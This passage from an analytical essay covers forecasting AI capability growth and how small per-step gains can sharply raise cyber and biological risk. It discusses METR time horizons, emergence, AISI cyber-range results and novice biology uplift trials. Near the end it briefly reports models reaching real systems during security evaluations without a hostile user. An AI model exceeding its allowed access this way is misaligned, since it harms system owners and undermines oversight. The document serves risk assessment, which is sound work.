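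It is also unclear how far the trend applies outside tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on the work in METR's November update that requires judgement. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so these results show a lag rather than a plateau.

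A lag can still matter a great deal for forecasts about real work. Naam estimated that if the benchmark trend held, the best models of September 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for research inside the company. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period, and the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation. Even so, a forecaster who needs to know when AI can do messy research should not simply apply the doubling time from tidy tasks.

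### How other extrapolations went wrong

METR's exponential was also too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Three seven-month doublings would have taken the best models to eight hours by November 2026, less than a third of the 27 hours METR found on its new tasks. The exponential had roughly the right shape, but its growth rate was an average over a period in which growth was speeding up.

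Some forecasters expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) describes having seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with a doubling time of about 135 days compared with 210, but it included no very large jumps. METR's central estimate passed eight hours about six months after GPT-5, with Opus 4.6.

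In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra allowed for some recent acceleration. Opus 4.6 then came out with a horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

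By November, the January forecast looked closer than the revision. A 27-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach about 35 hours at the end of December and 100 hours only around June 2027. The comparison is imperfect, because Cotra was forecasting performance on tasks like those in METR's older set and doubted that METR could build enough of them to measure it. Still, the revision relied heavily on one estimate with a very wide interval, which Cotra rightly considered noisy. If 12 hours was too high, progress up to February had been slower than it looked.

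Cotra also suggested why the trend might stop being meaningful. A one-hour debugging task is hard to split, but people usually divide a month-long software project into smaller pieces. If AI systems could do 80-hour tasks reliably, teams of them might make steady progress on projects of any size. The horizon could then jump from weeks to years without a comparable jump in the underlying skills. Cotra thought this probably would not fully work, because someone has to divide the project well and people benefit from understanding the whole project.

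Epoch AI tested extrapolations more systematically in its study of acceleration. It fitted eight types of curve to the early part of each record, predicted the later part, then added one observation and repeated this. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. For three of the four measures, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

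A change of slope like that can make a good forecast badly wrong. If a horizon of 10 minutes has been doubling every eight months, the old trend gives 80 minutes after two years. If a new method doubles the slope, the horizon reaches 640 minutes, which is 8 times the forecast. If it triples the slope, the horizon reaches 5,120 minutes, or 64 times the forecast, even before counting any one-off jump. An equally sudden slowdown would make the forecast too high.

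The study did not establish a single future growth rate, because several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. None of its eight curves approaches a limit, although one could have become flatter at a breakpoint. The study is therefore better evidence that progress sped up after reasoning models arrived than of how long the faster pace will last. Its three accelerating measures also covered mainly mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and use them for training.

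### When a logistic forecast works

A logistic forecast is much more reliable for a score on a fixed test whose ceiling is known, because the forecaster has to estimate only the slope and the date of the bend.

Suppose the best score on a test with a ceiling of 100% is 20% now and 50% six months later. The log-odds have risen from −1.39 to 0. If they kept rising at that rate, the score would reach 80% after a year and 94% after 18 months. If faulty items actually limited the score to 94%, the same calculation would give 78% and 90%. An error of six points in the ceiling changes these forecasts by only two to five points.

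Such a forecast can still get the date of saturation wrong. If a new training method doubled the pace after the first six months, the score would reach 94% six months early. But the score could not pass the ceiling, so the forecaster would still be right about where it would end.

Several tests have now reached that point. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A forecaster can safely predict that the FrontierMath score will rise by no more than two points, but this doesn't imply a limit on mathematical ability. The same model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

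## How a small gain in skill can bring a large rise in danger

When a benchmark score has only two points left to gain, further progress on that test will look small, but its effect outside the test can still be large. Many harmful projects succeed only if every step in a long series goes right, so a system that fails at 1% of steps rather than 5% may complete projects it used to fail at. Danger can also rise sharply because a system masters the one step that attackers could not do, because attackers can keep trying, or because more people become able to try. Simple formulas describe all of these effects, and each effect eventually levels off.

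### Long chains

Suppose that a project has n steps, that each succeeds with probability p, and that the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds for the others. The chance that every step succeeds is:

P = p^n

If a task has 20 independent steps and all of them must succeed, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of completing the task from 36% to 82%. On a benchmark that tests single steps, the same improvement adds four percentage points to the score.

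Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this formula to work out how long a task a system can complete. If H is the number of steps and s is the required chance of success, then p^H = s, which gives:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | under 0.01% | 3 |
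| 90% | 12% | under 0.01% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 98% | 67% | 13% | 34 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

Raising p from 80% to 90% adds about three steps to the length in the last column, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds more than 600. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69/(1 − p) for a 50% chance of success, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

The slowdown claim and the nonlinear-risk claim can describe the same progress. Suppose the length of the task a system completes half the time doubles every year, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The success rate per step must then be 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. On a test of single steps, the yearly gains shrink from 21 points to 1, so progress seems to be ending, even though the last few points before the ceiling can make long projects feasible.

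Sinha and colleagues were writing about the economic value of AI, but the same arithmetic applies to a cyberattack. The length of feasible projects can grow rapidly even as a score flattens. This doesn't happen every time a score flattens, because p may really have stopped rising.

### How far models get along a chain

Sinha and colleagues tested how task length alone affects models by designing a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

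Five of the seven models in the main experiment were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by the fifteenth turn, even the best of them, which had 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of having answered every turn correctly. The models could easily look up a number or add two numbers, but they struggled to do both while keeping track of the total. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, even though most of them had started out equally accurate.

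The models also became less accurate as they went along. Sinha and colleagues suspected that a model's own mistakes were part of the cause, so they replaced its earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. This happened even to models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. For such models, p^n overestimates the chance of getting all n steps right if p is the accuracy on the first step.

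Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They also completed far longer chains. When the team put all the words into a single prompt, the longest list that each model could add up at least 80% of the time was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the errors were independent, these lengths imply a success rate per step of 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A test of single additions would hardly separate these two models, even though GPT-5's longest list was 18 times as long.

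All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the team tested the leading ones on only 20 to 50 lists each. A long sum is also easier than most long projects, because a model can add its parts in any order. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

### When steps are not independent

Failures often share a cause. Suppose that half of a system's projects are familiar and it never fails on those, but it fails at 10% of the steps in unfamiliar ones. Its average success rate is 95% per step, and it completes 56% of 20-step projects, compared with 36% if failures were independent. If its failure rate on unfamiliar projects falls to 2% per step, its average rises to 99% and it completes 83%. The same four-point gain adds 27 points to the completion rate, compared with 46 if failures were independent. At a given average, shared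 causes make a system more likely to complete long projects, but they also make the completion rate rise less steeply as the average improves.

Error correction can also raise the success rate on long tasks. If a system makes mistakes on 5% of steps but notices and repairs four-fifths of them, only 1% of steps end in failure, and its success rate over 20 steps is again 82%. A benchmark that scores only first attempts at single steps would not measure this improvement.

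Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, looked for the same pattern in METR's results on software tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The agent's 50% time horizon, T, is then its half-life, and its chance of completing a task of length t is:

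S = (1/2)^(t/T)

An agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time. Its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord judged that this curve fit the data roughly as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. It did not fit the results for people, who completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. That implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Perhaps people are better at recovering from mistakes, although Ord noted that averaging over people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

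Hamilton (2026) then let the failure rate change during a task, using a standard formula from survival analysis:

S = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. A κ of 1 gives Ord's half-life, and a κ below 1 means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and a κ of about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate was probably not constant.

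The choice of curve matters most far from the 50% point. For an agent with a 10-hour horizon, a constant failure rate implies 25% success on 20-hour tasks and 99% success on tasks of about nine minutes. With a κ of 0.6, the agent would succeed at 35% of the 20-hour tasks but reach 99% only on tasks of half a minute. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, and by Ord's account it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. So nobody knows how long a project the best systems can complete almost without fail. A METR researcher has estimated that measuring such horizons properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

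The evidence that failure rates fall during a task is also weaker than it looks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, and that in each hour an agent fails at 10% of the remaining easy tasks and 50% of the remaining hard ones. It completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks. Its failure rate appears to drop from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second, although the rate is constant within every task.

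Zhao also tested whether steps stay equally hard when a task gets longer. An open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through 100 chains of arithmetic eight times at each of two lengths, 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones. In a later experiment, most of the gap came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps than when it had 48. Both models are small and the task is artificial, but a forecaster who predicts success on long tasks by multiplying success rates from short ones could overestimate it.

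### The missing step

Steps are rarely equally difficult. If they have different chances of success, the chance of completing the project is their product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose an attack on a payment network has three stages. The attackers have a 90% chance of getting in, a 2% chance of taking control of the payment system and a 90% chance of moving the money out. Their overall chance of success is 1.6%. If an AI system makes the break-in certain, the overall chance rises only to 1.8%. If it instead raises the chance of taking control to 50%, the overall chance rises to 40.5%, 25 times the original figure.

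An extra percentage point on the weakest stage adds 0.81 points to the overall chance, compared with 0.018 points on either of the others. Doubling any stage's success rate would double the overall chance, but a rate that is already 90% cannot double.

If AI systems cannot do one necessary stage of a harmful task, getting better at the others does not raise the overall chance of success. Once a system learns the missing stage, all the earlier progress counts at once. The longer that takes, the better systems may have become at everything else. A general capability index can therefore be a poor guide to this kind of danger. It may climb for years while the overall chance stays at zero, then rise very little in the month when a system learns the missing stage.

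The same arithmetic can also justify less concern, as in the flat case of the first worked example, where the attackers also needed hardware that few suppliers sold. Forecasters also have to consider what people can do without AI, since a team with an expert in payment systems can already handle that stage. In the three-stage example, the chance of success stops rising at 81% even if taking control becomes certain, because attackers can still fail to get in or to move the money.

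### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can try k times needs only one success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

If an attacker makes k independent attempts, each with probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is roughly k times p while that chance is small, so ten times as many attempts mean about ten times the danger. AI can increase both numbers, by making each attempt more likely to succeed and by letting attackers make more attempts. When k is large, the overall chance rises fastest when p is near zero. For an attacker with 100 attempts, raising p from 0 to 1% raises the overall chance from 0 to about 63%, and further increases in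 p can add at most 37 percentage points.

Real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that when AI systems tried one of METR's tasks several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Trying again therefore turns fewer failures into successes than the formula implies.

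How much this matters depends on whether the attacker needs a particular target. Suppose a 1% success rate means that one hospital in 100 is defenceless against the AI system and the other 99 are immune. A thousand attempts on one randomly chosen hospital still have a 1% chance of succeeding. But a gang that tries 100 randomly chosen hospitals has a 63% chance of finding at least one it can break into, as the formula predicts.

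Failed attempts can also alert the defenders. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 10% chance of getting the attacker permanently locked out, the overall chance of success is at most 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 9%, however many attempts the attacker plans. Better detection can therefore offset much of the advantage of being able to try many times.

### More people who are able to try

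AI can also lower the skill a person needs. If skill follows a bell curve, the share of people with enough skill is 1 − Φ(z), where z is the required skill in standard deviations above the average and Φ(z) is the share of people below that level.

| Required skill (standard deviations above average) | People who qualify, per million | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | |
| 3 | 1,350 | 43-fold |
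| 2 | 22,750 | 17-fold |
| 1 | 158,700 | 7-fold |
| 0 | 500,000 | 3-fold |

Lowering the skill requirement from three standard deviations above the average to two lets about 17 times as many people meet it. Lowering it from two to one multiplies their number by only 7, because a bell curve falls more steeply, in proportional terms, farther from the average.

Very few of these people want to cause harm. Suppose that 10,000 people worldwide would carry out a certain attack if they could, and that their skills are spread like everyone else's. The same fall in the requirement raises the number who can do it from about 14 to about 228, and the number can never exceed 10,000. If would-be attackers are typically one standard deviation less skilled than the population, fewer of them can carry out the attack, but the number grows by a larger factor, from an average of 0.3 people to 14.

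The factor of 17 assumes that skill follows a bell curve, which may be a poor fit for the most skilled people. It also assumes that AI helps everyone equally. If an AI system is mainly useful to people who already know enough to spot its mistakes, it will make experts more productive without adding many new attackers.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The formula for long chains is also central to a dispute about whether abilities appear without warning as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of short arithmetic problems, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the version with 13 billion parameters did far better than chance.

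A flat score on a test does not necessarily mean that models have reached a limit. In the Word in Context test, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its basic design was the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing, with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design.

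*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced many of these jumps to how researchers scored the answers. If an answer has five digits and earns a point only when all five are right, a model that gets each digit right with probability p scores roughly p^5. As p rises from 50% to 70% and then 90%, the score rises from 3% to 17% and then 59%.

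Researchers tested GPT-3's apparent jumps in arithmetic skill in two ways. When they kept the same answers but counted wrong digits, the jumps became smooth gains. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance. A model that is right once in 1,000 tries will usually score zero on a 100-question test. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the jumps that researchers had listed occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

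Scoring does not explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already called it an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose a category. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two broad knowledge tests began to improve once a model's loss fell below a certain level, even when scored by the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

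Some harms are all-or-nothing, so Schaeffer went too far in telling Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that the finding could perhaps end the worry about unpredictable new abilities in larger models. A thief who has five of the six digits of a safe's combination gets no money, and an attack program that almost works gives no access. For such harms, the all-or-nothing scoring that produces the jump matches the real outcome. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) raises a similar objection about a word-unscrambling test, where partial credit was a poor guide to how many words the models got exactly right. Other harms come in degrees. A fraudster who deceives 90 people instead of 100 still makes most of the money, so smooth scoring suits that case better.

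Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sudden change can be predictable. If an attack requires 20 independent steps, each with probability p of success, the chance of completing it is p^20. A forecaster who can measure p will see it rise long before the first complete attack. The reliability of this warning depends on how well the forecaster has listed the steps and estimated how far their failures are linked.

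### Predicting the jumps

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews several ways to get such warnings. One is to sample a model's answers so many times that even a tiny success rate becomes measurable. With 10,000 attempts, a rate of 0.1% gives about ten successes, whereas an ordinary test would probably show none. Another is to predict a larger model's loss from the computing power used to train it, and then predict its performance from the loss. A third is to use easier, related tasks as early indicators.

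According to Berti and colleagues, models that differ only in the random numbers used in training can fall into two groups, one with an ability and one without it. The average over many training runs then rises gradually, even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. A forecaster could at best give the probability that the next model will have it.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that in controlled experiments, accuracy on a task often follows a simple formula based on training computation. Outside such experiments, sudden jumps, noisy measurements and differences in training methods frequently break the pattern. Post-training can bring out latent abilities, so two models trained with similar amounts of computation can perform very differently. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes predicting task performance reliably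 as an unsolved problem, and in October 2026 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of new abilities as contested. Forecasters can hope for some warning that a jump is near, but they cannot reliably predict when it will happen.

### Where the curves flatten

Plotted against the chance of success per step, p^n gets steeper all the way to 100%. Plotted against capability, it usually makes an S, because each further unit of capability adds less to the chance per step. The table measures capability in log-odds per step and assumes that steps and attempts are independent:

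| Capability | Success per step | 20 steps, 100 attempts | 20 steps, one attempt | 100 steps, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 17% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 88.1% | over 99.9% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 3 | 95.3% | over 99.9% | 38% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 98.2% | over 99.9% | 70% | 16% |
| 5 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 87% | 51% |
| 6 | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 95% | 78% |

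For the 100-step project, almost all of the rise in danger comes after the per-step score passes 95%. If faulty items capped a single-step benchmark at 94%, scores on it would stop rising before the danger had grown much.

For an attacker with 100 attempts at a 20-step project, the danger has already levelled off by the time the score reaches 88%. Someone who waited for the last few points before the ceiling would miss the rise. The range of scores over which danger rises fastest depends on the number of steps and attempts, which cannot be worked out from a benchmark score.

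The curves can also level off well below 100%. If every version of the project needs a component that suppliers will sell to only one would-be attacker in ten, the average chance of success can't pass 10%, however capable the AI system becomes.

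## Where danger has risen steeply and where other limits hold it back

Tests suggest that danger is rising much faster in cybersecurity than in biology. In 2026, AI systems went from occasionally taking over a small simulated company network to taking over a much harder one in every completed run. But in the largest laboratory trial of its kind, novices with AI help were no more likely to complete a set of biology tasks than novices without it. The comparison is uneven because the laboratory trial used models more than a year older than those that took over the harder network.

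### Simulated company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an AI system must take over without human help. One of the earlier ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI deliberately left a route through the network for models to find.

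Models got further along this route for a year and a half before any reached the end. AISI reported that, with a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. With ten times the budget, Opus 4.6 averaged 16. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10. It also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which AISI had not seen any model do before. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could be due to chance.

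The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI published the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Network | Model | Complete successes | Median time | Median cost |
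|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps) | Claude Opus 4.6 | none | | |
| The Last Ones (32 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Both Astra models have a perfect score, so the success rate can no longer distinguish them, but the newer model's successes cost about 60% less. Its best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Lower costs let an attacker with a fixed budget try more targets.

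The test differed from a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Automated controls protected the network, but no security team was watching, so the result is not evidence that the models could avoid detection or keep their access on a live network. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker who had already broken in would. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one, and AISI plans to test the two separately.

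*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. This leaves fewer ways in, which makes an attack harder, but also less to search, which makes it easier. AISI calls the result a floor rather than a ceiling. Many real systems are also easier targets than Zero Energy. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

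The sample was also small. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 74%. Even that would be far above GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, although AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

### How much of the jump comes from scoring

A general capability index would have given little warning of the jump from zero to 100% success on Zero Energy between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 has 150 points and Astra 166, a gain of about 1.2 points a month between August 2025 and September 2026. OpenAI released Sol in July 2026, and outsiders were testing Astra by late September, so at the average pace the index would have risen by about three points between the two models. Even a gap twice as large would have looked like ordinary progress.

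All-or-nothing scoring explains some of the difference. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed six more steps on average than Opus 4.6, a gain of about a third, but the rate of complete success rose from zero to 30%. The headline result for Zero Energy counts only complete solutions, so it leaves out any partial progress by GPT-5.6 Sol. If Zero Energy also took 32 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 91% to 99.8% would raise the completion rate from 5% to 95%. That would still be a large improvement, because the error rate per step would fall more than fiftyfold.

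Tests with many separate challenges give a less dramatic comparison of the same two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests AI systems for security risks, includes these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
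| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 1.4 |

Astra succeeded between 2 and 4.5 times as often as Sol, except on the elite challenges, which neither model could solve. The improvement is therefore not just a product of one all-or-nothing test, but its apparent size depends heavily on the test used. Astra still has room to improve. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI measured only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with software weaknesses from the previous three months.

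Scoring may not fully explain the sudden rise either. AISI reported that both Astra models did original security research on Zero Energy, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. If a network without a planted route can be beaten only this way, GPT-5.6 Sol may have lacked a necessary ability rather than been slightly too unreliable at every step. The success rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, average progress along the route would have been a better early warning than the count of complete successes, as it was on The Last Ones.

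### Laboratory trials with novices

In biology, the best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and gave 77 access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

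| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

One fewer person succeeded on the main measure in the AI group than in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was with the internet alone.

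The trial turned out to be too small because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it, also far too high. At the actual completion rate without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its null result is therefore weak evidence against a moderate benefit.

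Other measures suggest that AI did help. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Models made similar partial gains on The Last Ones before any of them finished it. This doesn't imply that complete success in the laboratory will follow on a similar schedule, because a better model doesn't automatically come with people who are more skilled at lab work.

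Two other laboratory trials from 2025 were far smaller. One, with eight participants, found no evidence of a benefit. The other, with ten, showed a trend in favour of AI but was too small to settle the matter (both trials are reviewed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026).

### The gap between written tests and the bench

AI systems of the same period did very well on virology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a METR (2026) note by one of the trial's senior authors. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that on the Virology Capabilities Test, which contains questions of this kind, the leading model scored 43.8% and the experts 22.1%.

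AI also helped novices a great deal on written and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared 57 novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they did better than experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken without AI. The models often did better still alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Only ten participants did the multiple-choice and short written tests, so the exact ratio calls for caution.

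Zhang's team found a large benefit and Hong's did not, though both used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The tasks, rather than the age of the models, must account for much of the difference. In the laboratory, participants had to identify the right materials from an inventory, operate unfamiliar equipment and notice when something had gone wrong. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text does.

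Wrong advice from the models was an obstacle for the novices, in addition to their missing hand skills. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that such advice was frequent. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. The trial may therefore understate how much current models would help, but only another laboratory trial could show how much of their advice novices could put into practice.

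Current models still seem to lack some of an experienced scientist's judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to the older Lab-Bench, tested five AI agents on deciding what to do next in 20 real laboratory projects, using the projects' records. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the relevant knowledge but did not use it. The criteria followed what each laboratory had decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks, and the benchmark has only 20 tasks. Still, the results make it less likely that the gap between written tests and practical work is only a matter of hands-on skill.

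### Limits outside the model

Physical work needs materials, equipment and a place to do it. Hong and colleagues supplied all three, so their participants skipped some of the hardest parts of a real project. The participants also completed the tasks separately instead of combining them. A computer attack has fewer physical requirements. Once a model can carry out an attack, anyone with access to the model, some computing power and a target can in principle repeat it. This is one reason danger may rise more closely with capability in cybersecurity.

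Lack of laboratory experience should not be treated as a fixed barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and co-authors at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, 2026) argues that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, which researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks, so most beginners can still fail at a sequence of tasks even if each skill is learnable on its own.

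Automation could reduce the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and coordinate the machines that carry them out. But people built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, and dealt with some equipment failures. Its demonstrations did not involve cells or animals. AutoDNA shifts the expertise from the person requesting an experiment to the people running the facility, who can choose to screen requests.

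Danger also depends on whether anyone wants to use a capability to do harm. AISI instructed its models to attack, and Hong and colleagues paid their participants, so neither study depended on someone already wanting to do harm. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but not to change their goals fundamentally. If so, AI mostly increases the harm done by people who already mean to do it. The summer's security evaluations are a partial exception, since models reached real systems without a hostile user.

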